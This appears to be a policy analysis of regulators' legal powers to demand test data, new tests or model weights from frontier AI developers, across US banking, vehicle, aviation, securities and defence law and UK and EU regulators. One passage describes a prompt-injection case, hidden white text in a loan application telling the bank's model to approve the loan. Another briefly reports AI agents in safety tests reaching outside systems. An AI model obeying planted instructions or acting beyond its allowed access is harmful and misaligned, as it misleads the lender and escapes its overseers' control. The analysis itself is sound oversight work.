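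For 15 years, examiners assessed those tests using guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance, SR 26-2, still describes how to validate a model, which includes checking that the design makes sense and comparing the model's output with actual outcomes. For example, if a model predicts which borrowers will default, the bank compares those predictions with the real defaults.

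The new guidance does little to help anyone get test data on frontier models. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it sets no testing standard for the models that frontier developers sell. It also isn't enforceable. The OCC writes that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

Examiners can still see a bank's records on generative AI, because that right comes from statute, and they can still act against unsafe or unsound banking. But guidance affects which records exist, since a bank under less pressure to test will have less to show an examiner. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old version. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls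 for tools outside the guidance, which in practice leaves the choice of tests to the bank. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of generative AI and agents, so they may eventually set a standard.

### How far examiners can reach a bank's supplier

A bank that rents a frontier model can't hand over test data that the developer never shared with it. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives supervisors another way to seek that data. If a bank has an outside company perform certain services, the bank's federal supervisor can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must also tell the supervisor about the arrangement within 30 days.

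Congress had cheque sorting and bookkeeping in mind, but the Act also covers other clerical, accounting and statistical work, and similar functions. Reading loan files fits that description fairly well, though a judge would have the final say. A developer could object that it only sells a general tool, and that the maker of a spreadsheet program doesn't do its customers' accounts. That comparison is weaker when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer is then processing the bank's documents itself.

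Even if the Act applies, it covers only the developer's service to the bank. Examiners could ask how often the model misreads a balance sheet, how the developer protects the bank's data, and what changed in the last update. They would struggle to justify demanding biological-weapons tests, or results for a model that no bank uses. Because bank examinations are confidential, the public might never learn that an agency had examined a frontier developer.

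### Cars: crash reports and recalls

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before it goes on sale. It can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. When investigating possible defects, it can require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". NHTSA uses this power in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) to collect crash reports from named companies.

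The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report a serious crash within five days of hearing about it, even through an unverified allegation, if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, they also include crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and companies must report many less serious crashes the following month.

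This version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) reports that the agency decided in May to keep the order unchanged for now and was planning a rule to make it part of its regulations. The order then named 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours. The agency publishes them but lets companies request confidentiality for the three items outside researchers would probably most like to read: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

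The reports give an incomplete picture of safety. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage with them, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone. It also turned down proposals to add near-misses and independent verification. Senator Markey's office argues that Tesla's automated reporting may miss some of the worst crashes, because a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends the data. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla had filed crash reports months late (ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla faces new federal probe into delayed accident reporting*). NHTSA says the reports are only an early warning, and that it also uses complaints, police reports and its own investigations. Even complete reporting would miss some dangerous driving, because a car can run a red light without hitting anything. When NHTSA looked into whether Tesla's software ran red lights, it had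 62 complaints but only 14 reports under the order, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

NHTSA gets most of its test data through investigations. In October 2024, after receiving crash reports, it began examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 driver-assistance system, failed to warn drivers when fog, glare or dust blinded its cameras. The investigation covered 2,410,002 vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had linked the problem to nine incidents, with two injuries and one death (E&E News, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*).

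In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many with long lists of sub-questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demands every test, simulation and study related to the problem, including drafts and planned tests. For the software that detects poor visibility, it asks for counts of correct and incorrect detections, the size of the training and test sets, and ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. Tesla also had to describe relevant changes it might send to cars in the next 120 days. The letter lists 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each one matches what the system did in testing or on the road.

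The letter doesn't order new tests, but it could require Tesla to do other new work. One request is for the distance at which the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla had never measured this, it could send comparable data or, if it had none, explain how much worse it expected the system to perform.

NHTSA gave Tesla six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of the requests, including the main one for test records (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). The new deadline was almost two years after the investigation began, and Tesla had released two major versions of FSD in the meantime. The fines are modest for a large company. At the maximum of $27,874 a day, one violation would cost about $10 million a year and take nearly 14 years to reach the cap of $139 million. But NHTSA can ask a court to order an answer, and the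 possibility of a forced recall of three million cars is a much stronger reason to cooperate than the fines.

### Regulators that can go straight to a developer

NHTSA can require crash reports directly from companies that develop driving software, even if they have never built a car. Its crash-reporting order treats the software as vehicle equipment, which makes the developer a manufacturer. If a frontier developer made a model that drove cars on public roads, NHTSA could add the company to the order. The order also covers prototypes, so the agency could learn about an unreleased driving model, but only after a crash. A dashboard chatbot that recommends restaurants would almost certainly fall outside the order.

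Aviation law regulates suppliers indirectly, through certification of the finished aircraft. Mark and Scher explain that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and all its component parts. Its rules also require the applicant to allow any inspection, ground test or flight test that the agency needs. If a manufacturer put a frontier model in the cockpit, the FAA could insist on testing it, and could refuse the certificate if the model's developer wouldn't cooperate.

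The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has authority over a developer that wants to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI filed to do in 2026, regardless of what customers do with its model. The developer can't complete the sale until its registration takes effect, and SEC staff can ask for material that supports what it tells investors. If the prospectus said that outside testers had found a model safe, SEC staff could ask for the testers' report. But the SEC's job is to make sure investors know the risks, so a frank warning that the model might be dangerous could be enough to satisfy it.

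### A frontier model inside a bank

Suppose a large bank uses a frontier model, through the developer's interface, to read small-business loan applications and recommend which to accept. Before launch, bank staff tested the model on 5,000 old loans and compared its recommendations with the borrowers' repayment records. The model did well overall but recommended rejecting too many restaurants. Examiners could get the test data and results from the bank, along with logs of the model's recommendations since launch.

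A loan applicant could hide a line of white text in a document, telling the model to approve the loan. The developer has probably tested how often such tricks work, but the bank may never have considered them. Examiners would have to get the test results from the developer, either under the Bank Service Company Act or by having the bank ask for them.

| Record | Who holds it | Could bank examiners get it? |
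|---|---|---|
| The bank's trial on old loans and its logs of live use | Bank | Yes |
| Test reports that the developer gave the bank | Both | Yes, from the bank |
| Tests of the model's resistance to hidden instructions | Developer | Probably, if the Act covers the service |
| A list of changes to the versions the bank has used | Developer | Probably, on the same condition |
| Red-team results on biological weapons | Developer | Probably not |
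| Tests of an unreleased model | Developer | Only if the bank is trying the model out |
| The model weights | Developer | Very unlikely, because examiners could do their job without them |

A regulator that asks for test data through the bank avoids a legal dispute over the Act, but its success depends on the bank's bargaining power. A group of large banks might persuade a developer to share its test results, while a small bank would probably have to accept the standard terms or do without the model.

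The FDA would face the same problem if a device maker built its product on this model, but the agency has a partial solution. A supplier can send confidential records directly to the FDA in a "master file", which reviewers can consult without showing it to the device maker. Filing one is voluntary, so a developer that earns little from medical devices might not do it. The device maker would then have to run its own tests instead or find a supplier willing to file.

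A developer answers directly to the FDA if it offers its own product for medical use. If it advertised its chatbot as a way to diagnose strokes, the chatbot would probably become a medical device, and the developer would have to supply the evidence. A chatbot offered only as a general assistant doesn't become a device just because people ask it about their symptoms, even if millions of people do.

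## What can regulators outside the United States demand under laws not written for AI models?

British and European regulators can demand some things that most US agencies can't. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can order an online service to run a new test and let officials watch. Data-protection authorities can enter a developer's premises and examine its computers, and the European Commission can order the largest platforms to give it access to their algorithms. These powers come from general laws rather than AI statutes such as the EU's AI Act, and each has a limited purpose. Ofcom and the Commission regulate online services, and data-protection authorities regulate the use of personal data, so a developer could usually object that a question about biological weapons has little to do with either.

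### Ofcom's power to order a test

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require any information it needs for its online safety work, including by making a company "obtain or generate information". Ofcom can also make a company let officials watch remotely, in real time, while its algorithms run or its staff perform a test. Neither the Defense Production Act nor the FTC's statutes grant such powers so explicitly.

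Ofcom concedes in its guidance on these powers that the main provision doesn't directly mention tests. It infers the power to require them from the part on remote viewing, which refers to "a test or demonstration of a kind required by a notice". The inference looks sound, because those words would be pointless if a notice could never require a test.

Suppose Ofcom wants to know whether Grok, the chatbot built into X, will undress people in photographs. It could send X a notice with 1,000 test prompts and pictures of adults who have agreed to take part. Their agreement matters because, since February 2026, British law has banned creating or requesting undressed images of people without their consent. X's engineers would run the prompts, normally on a separate test server, while Ofcom's staff watched through screen sharing. X would then report how many of the requests Grok carried out. If X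 later changed the safeguards, Ofcom could order the same test again.

Because Ofcom can choose the prompts, the company is less able to run an easy test. But Ofcom must give seven days' notice before it watches a test, and it usually discusses the test with the company first, so engineers have time to fix the weakness Ofcom plans to check. Ofcom can protect its test data with a password, which may make it harder to prepare this way. Its officials can't operate the service themselves, and it doesn't expect to order open-ended or continuous tests. Any test must be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of the results.

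If Ofcom suspects a breach, or a risk of one, it can appoint an outside expert to write a report, or make the company appoint one that Ofcom approves. The company has to pay the expert, and its staff and contractors have to help. The FTC normally needs a settlement to get an arrangement like this.

Ofcom can also send a notice to a company that doesn't run a regulated service but appears able to generate the information. For example, if a dating site used a rented AI model to screen messages, Ofcom could ask the model's developer to test how often the model missed threats. The Act's criminal penalties for ignoring a notice wouldn't apply to the developer, because they cover only the provider of the regulated service.

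### The chatbots Ofcom can't reach

The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces.

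In Grok's case, this meant that Ofcom could investigate images that people made with Grok and shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which is run by X's sister company xAI. Ofcom could still investigate whether children could use that service to see pornography.

A model that writes software for businesses would probably also be outside the Act. Ofcom might be able to justify asking whether a chatbot with web search gives users instructions for terrorist attacks, because some of that material is illegal content. A test with the safeguards off would be much harder to justify, since the Act deals with what people encounter on the service they use.

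Ofcom also has little power over an unreleased model until a regulated service plans to use it. The Act then requires the service to assess the risks before making a significant change to its design. However, the company has to send Ofcom its assessment only if Ofcom formally asks for it.

### Ofcom's investigation of Grok

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. It opened a formal investigation a week later and began sending X legally binding requests for information the week after that. Ofcom has not published the requests, so it is unclear whether any of them made X run a test.

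According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the evidence it gathered revealed a different problem: some accounts could see pornography on X without proving that they belonged to adults. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children from such material, without deciding whether X had broken the law, so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

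Ofcom announced new restrictions on Grok the same day, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The investigation has therefore led to product changes, but nine months after opening it, Ofcom still hadn't reached even a provisional decision on X's duties over illegal images. It promised another update by the end of the year, and none had surfaced by 5 December.

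### What data-protection authorities can inspect

Developers train models on text and images, much of it about identifiable people. Data-protection law applies to that training, so the authorities that enforce it can ask about a model long before its release. The FTC finds it harder to justify questions about unreleased models.

Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets every national data protection authority obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work. The authority can also enter a company's premises and access its "data processing equipment and means", following national procedure. A company that refuses access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

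Britain has kept a similar law since leaving the EU. The law's main inspection tool is the assessment notice, described in *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146*. A new Information Commission took over this power from the Information Commissioner on 30 September 2026, though people still generally call the regulator the ICO. The regulator's staff can enter a developer's premises, examine documents and equipment, copy information and watch the company process personal data. They can also interview employees, but only those who are willing, whereas the FTC can compel testimony.

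Since February 2026, the regulator has also been able to make a company commission and pay for a report on a specified matter from an approved person. It could plausibly use this power to have an outsider run a new test of whether a model repeats private details from its training data, though that would test only a privacy risk.

A company that appeals against an assessment notice normally doesn't have to comply until the appeal ends. The regulator can shorten the wait to seven days if the matter is urgent, or to less if it also has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. An FTC demand is usually much harder to challenge before complying.

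The GDPR also gives developers a reason to test their models even without an order, because they have to be able to show that they are complying. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said that authorities deciding whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous should look at how thoroughly the developer tested it against attempts to extract that data. A developer with no test results would have trouble showing that its model is anonymous.

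### ChatGPT in Italy, and the ICO's talks with developers

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority used its power to restrict data processing and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step at which users confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, within a month of the order. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court. The order addressed privacy and children's access, and did not require OpenAI to test the model for dangerous abilities.

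The ICO has mostly negotiated with developers. In 2025 it chose 11 developers of large models for supervision, partly based on their market share and their risk of breaking the rules. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have changed how they handle personal data or promised to, according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). The changes include clearer information for users and tougher checks on the developers' safeguards.

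The eleventh was xAI. The ICO paused that work when it opened formal investigations of X and xAI on 3 February 2026. ICO (2026) said the investigations would cover the processing of personal data in relation to Grok and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images. According to Ofcom's note on the case, the ICO would look at Grok's development as well as its deployment. This gives the ICO a way to examine the standalone service that Ofcom couldn't investigate. The xAI investigation was still under way in October.

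By then the ICO was also asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments of AI agents, some of which had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. It also questioned Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement. The ICO made these enquiries without issuing assessment notices, but they suggest it thinks data-protection law can apply to a safety test that goes wrong, even if the public has never used the model.

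### The European Commission and the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has extra rules for platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 69, the Commission's inspectors can enter a provider's premises, copy its records, and require it to give access to its IT systems and algorithms and explain them. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms without an inspection and appoint outside experts to help.

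The Act doesn't define "access" to an algorithm. The Commission could argue that access includes sending prompts to a model and recording the answers, since reading a large AI model's code reveals little about how it behaves. A platform would probably accept this kind of testing more readily than a demand for a copy of the model.

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok. It had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about the chatbot until the end of the year. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its own inquiry on 17 February into the use of Europeans' personal data in the images. We found no final decision in either case as of 5 December.

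In urgent cases, the Commission can order a platform to take interim measures during an investigation. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a rewards programme in TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that TikTok had launched in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok suspended the programme itself and later agreed to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The Commission could try this with an AI feature on a large platform, but not with a model that a developer uses only in-house.

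### How the powers compare

| Demand | Ofcom | Data-protection authorities | European Commission | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from several agencies |
| New tests by the developer | Yes, of a regulated service | Possibly, of privacy risks | Risk assessment before a major new feature | Clear mainly for products such as medical devices |
| Use through an interface | Can watch staff use it | Can watch or examine it on site | Probably, as access to an algorithm | By contract, or perhaps by inspection |
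| Unreleased or unsafeguarded version | Unlikely before a service plans to use it | Possibly, for questions about personal data | Unlikely before a platform plans to use it | Records are much easier to get than the model |
| Weights | Unlikely | Arguable if they contain personal data | Arguable | No clear general power |
| Delay of release | Only by court order, for a continuing breach | Can ban the processing of personal data | Can order interim measures | Export controls, on doubtful legal grounds |

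Ofcom has the clearest power to order new tests, but it is poorly equipped to delay anything. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggests in a letter to a House of Lords committee that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take interim action in urgent cases (Griffiths, *Online Safety Act*, 2026). This is good evidence that Ofcom doesn't think it has that power now.

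### Enforcing a demand abroad

Most leading developers keep their models and senior engineers in the United States, but Ofcom can enter and search only British premises. Its power to watch a test remotely is more useful with these developers because it doesn't require them to have an office in Britain, though they still have to agree to show Ofcom the test.

Italy's authority ran into this problem with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 it asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, whether it stored the data in China and what it had used to train its models. The companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. Two days after asking, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority could make it harder for DeepSeek to do business in Italy, but it couldn't send inspectors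 to the company's offices in China. But DeepSeek hasn't rejected every foreign regulator, since it is on the ICO's list of ten developers.

A small foreign company can easily ignore Ofcom. By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Ofcom can't get a court to block a service just because its provider hasn't paid a fine. The fine for not answering a demand for information can also be small. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, but only £30,000 for failing to respond to a binding request.

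Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a developer with $50 billion in qualifying revenue, the maximum would be $5 billion. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay their fines because they typically have British assets that Ofcom can pursue through the courts. A large developer therefore has good reason to answer Ofcom's questions, even if the engineers who know the answers work in the United States.

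## Can a government obtain an unreleased model or its weights?

No US statute clearly lets the government order a developer to hand over an unreleased frontier model for testing. The nearest candidate is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. It works much better for products a company already sells than for a model nobody outside the company has used. A developer could also object by citing its property rights and the constitutional limits on searches. Property rights offer limited protection, because if Congress has authorised a demand, the government can still take the property, though it usually has to pay for it.

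### Three different requests

Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a newly trained model can break into a power grid's control systems. It could ask the developer to keep the model on its own servers and let CAISI staff send prompts over a secure connection. It could also send a team to test the model at the developer's offices, or ask for a copy of the weights.

Remote testing carries the least risk for the developer, which can limit what the testers do and cut off their access if something goes wrong. The main legal problem is finding a statute that covers remote testing. The government takes some risk because the developer may be able to read the prompts, and some of the best test questions about nuclear weapons or cyberattacks may be classified.

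Officials can see more on the developer's premises, including code, logs and perhaps other projects. But the developer has to let outsiders near machines that hold its most valuable secrets, and the Constitution's limits on searches apply if it doesn't consent.

If officials take a copy of the weights, the company depends on the government to keep it safe. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Intelligence agencies have lost dangerous software before. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency. An agency holding models from several developers would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

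CAISI could answer many questions about a model by testing it remotely, without having a copy. That would weaken the government's case for demanding a copy, since a judge would probably ask why remote testing wasn't enough.

### How Title I works

Title I gives the President two powers. The first is to require a company to accept an order and fill it before its other orders. It applies only to orders that the President considers necessary or appropriate for the national defence, and to companies the President finds capable of filling them. The second is to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers necessary or appropriate for the same purpose. Wilful disobedience carries the same maximum penalties as refusing a section 705 demand.

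The Commerce Department holds both powers for most industrial goods. It lets other agencies, including the Pentagon, put a priority rating of DO or DX on orders for approved programmes. A company must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before ordinary ones. *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) gives the company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though the deadline can be as short as six hours in an emergency. The company must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A developer that receives a rated order for a model could therefore have to place a rated order for computing power with its cloud provider.

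The government routinely issues priority orders but rarely uses its allocation power. It used allocation in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and in a 2020 rule that kept scarce masks and gloves in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Institute for Law & AI overlooked the 2020 rule when it wrote that nobody had used allocation since the end of the Cold War. There is still little precedent for what allocation allows.

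The Commerce Department's rules restrict allocation more than the statute does. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* (2026), the department can use allocation only if priority orders can't meet the need or would severely disrupt normal supply. It must first write a plan, and must spread the burden fairly among suppliers. It can then make a company reserve capacity, limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use, or order the company to take or stop a particular action.

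### The scarcity finding

Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. The President must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without significantly disrupting normal distribution and causing appreciable hardship.

Officials wouldn't need this finding to order one copy of a model for testing, because the order wouldn't control what everyone else can buy. They would probably need the finding to keep a model off the market until it passed a test. A finding of scarcity would be hard to defend, because the worry about a dangerous model is that too many people will have it. The government might argue that the limit wouldn't apply, because it mentions only "material" and access to a model is a service. That argument might fail for a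 release of the weights, because the Act's definition of materials includes products and some related technical information.

The Institute for Law & AI has suggested a more indirect use of allocation, in which the government could give AI chips only to companies that meet its licensing requirements, which could include testing. The chips are in fact scarce, but the institute calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive, and it would come close to the general licensing system that Congress has never passed.

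### When a company can refuse an order

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lets a company reject a priority order on several grounds, as long as it treats customers alike. The company can refuse if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", if the company doesn't supply the item or perform the service, or if it makes the item only for its own use and hasn't sold any in the past two years. The 2025 edition has the same grounds.

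Nobody has published a ruling on how these grounds apply to a frontier model, but the wording suggests the following answers.

| What the order asks for | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|
| Priority access to a model already on sale | No |
| That model without the usual restrictions on use | Arguable, because the restrictions may be regular terms of sale |
| An unreleased model that only the developer's staff use | Probably, because the developer makes it for its own use |
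| An unreleased model that selected customers already pay for | Probably not |
| A version without safeguards that staff use for red-teaming | Probably, because the developer makes it for its own use |
| A version that the developer would have to retrain | Probably, because the developer doesn't supply it |
| A copy of the weights | Probably, unless the developer supplies copies to others |
| A new evaluation by the developer's staff | Probably, unless the developer sells evaluations |

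Under the rule on items made for a company's own use, a company that has recently sold some of those items must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. A developer that gives a few paying customers early access to a model may therefore make it easier for the government to demand the same access. The quantity limit makes sense for machine parts but is hard to apply to software.

All these grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department can remove them, and the Pentagon would need its help to do so. A judge might then have to decide whether the statute itself allows the government to order something a company doesn't normally supply.

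The government also can't use Title I to require a private company to assist in the production of, or have "other involvement in", chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the President or a cabinet-level official authorises it. A developer might argue that supplying an unsafeguarded model to test whether it can design a pathogen counts as such involvement. The government would reply that the test is defensive, but getting authorisation first would be safer.

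### The February 2026 threat

Accounts differ on what Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act for, and the difference would matter a lot in court. An official quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described forcing Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. The sources for Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described the narrower step of using the existing software even if Anthropic didn't agree.

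Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic to supply the same model without those terms, or to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyses these as separate legal demands.

The government would argue that changing the contract terms doesn't change the product, since the weights and abilities stay the same, and that the allocation power lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are part of the service, so an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't sell. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

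The Commerce Department's rules make that less clear. The Pentagon already had Claude, so it lacked permission rather than supply. The rules also require a company to keep the terms it had before an allocation order, which fits poorly with an order meant to change those terms. An order aimed at Anthropic alone would be hard to describe as spreading the burden fairly. Commerce could amend the rules, but Congress requires it to use ordinary rule-making procedure, which would take much longer than the three days Hegseth gave Anthropic.

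The priority power might have suited the Pentagon better, but Anthropic could then have refused because the Pentagon wouldn't accept its regular terms. The government could reply that Anthropic had already relaxed many of those terms for defence customers, so they weren't very regular. But Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included the two disputed uses.

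Retraining looks much more like making a new product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said that the government can require companies to accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, disagrees. According to Rozenshtein, Baker thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended this. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But that may only let the President prioritize existing development work, not decide what a company develops.

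Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused the request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while Congress wrote Title I to let the government direct industry. The government's case against Anthropic would therefore have been stronger than its case against Apple, though still doubtful.

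The work would also have depended on Anthropic's staff. Under Title I, the President could order the company to retrain Claude but couldn't order its engineers to stay, because the title excludes contracts of employment.

Amodei called it "inherently contradictory" to threaten Anthropic with both the Act and designation as a supply-chain risk, because the first implies that Claude is essential and the second that it is dangerous. That is a good objection to the Pentagon's plan, but it would be much weaker against a demand for testing, since a government may want to examine a model precisely because it thinks the model is dangerous.

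Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources, not to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Nobody tested these arguments in court. On 27 February the administration turned to the stop-use order and the supply-chain designation instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). No Title I order against an AI developer is publicly known.

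### What this means for a testing order

An order for testing would raise some of the same questions, but the developer may not have to make anything new. Developers often keep versions without the usual safeguards for their own red-teaming. If such a version exists, the dispute would be about whether the government can buy it, and a purchase is easier to defend than forcing the developer to retrain a model.

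Anthropic deployed its Claude Gov models on the government's classified networks, so a copy of the weights is presumably on servers there. But a contract to run a model doesn't necessarily let officials move the weights to another machine or alter them.

CAISI would also have to fit its tests within an approved defence programme. It could probably do this for tests concerning cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it would be much harder for a general inquiry into whether a model shares human values.

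### The lost power to requisition

Title II of the 1950 Act let the President requisition property for national defence. Congress added a power to condemn property in 1951. Both powers ended on 30 June 1953, and Congress formally repealed the title in 2009.

A developer could argue that this history rules out using Title I to take its weights. If the power to "allocate" already included taking ownership of property, Congress would hardly have needed a separate title for it. The government's best reply is that it wants only a copy, so the developer keeps the original and can go on selling access. That reply works for a temporary copy that officials must delete after testing, but it is less convincing if the government wants to keep the copy and use it as it likes.

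Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, another seizure power still in force, lets the President order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses, the government can take over its plant and pay fair compensation. This was the other statute that President Truman's lawyers chose not to use in the steel case. Section 18 might cover a military version of Claude if weights count as articles or materials, but not a CAISI test of a commercial model.

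The government could also offer money under Title III of the Defense Production Act, which funds industrial capacity needed for national defence. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced plans to spend up to $150 million of Title III money on refineries and related facilities. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the government could attach oversight conditions to Title III contracts. For example, it could help pay for a secure testing centre if the developer agreed to bring its unreleased models there. The President would first have to determine that there is a shortfall in something essential to national defence.

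### Would the government have to pay for a model?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and the agency could use the data when considering competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

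The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed protection for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law specified how the agency could use the data, and Monsanto still submitted more because it wanted permission to sell pesticides, so the Court found no taking of the later data. A government that wants test data in return for a licence should therefore say from the start who will see it.

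*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits how far the government can take this idea. A Depression-era programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, in one year without payment. The government argued that growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court held that physically taking the raisins required compensation, just as taking land would. It distinguished Monsanto's case by noting that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

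A frontier model that can attack a power grid has more in common with the pesticides in *Monsanto* than with the raisins in *Horne*. That should help a government that demands information about the danger as a condition of a licence. It helps less with a demand for the weights, because Monsanto handed over data about its products, not everything a competitor would need to make them. *Horne* concerned physical goods, so a developer relying on it would have to persuade a judge that copying a file is like seizing them. The developer would still have its model afterwards, which weakens the comparison, but much of a trade secret's value lies in keeping others from having it.

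Government visits to a developer's offices could separately count as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The majority said that reasonable searches, and inspections required for health and safety permits, generally wouldn't be takings. A week of testing by CAISI under a proper inspection law would probably fit that exception, but a permanent office for government testers inside the company might not.

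If copying the weights is a taking, a court has to put a price on them, usually their market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Horne*, the government had already valued the missing raisins at about $484,000 when it fined the growers. Leading developers almost never sell their weights, so there is no comparable market price for them.

A Second World War case, *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), may offer a better guide. The Army took over an Omaha laundry for several years and then returned it. The Court held that the owner could recover more than rent for the building, because the business might have lost customers while the Army was using its plant. For weights, the equivalent would be a fee for the period of use plus compensation for any lasting harm to the business.

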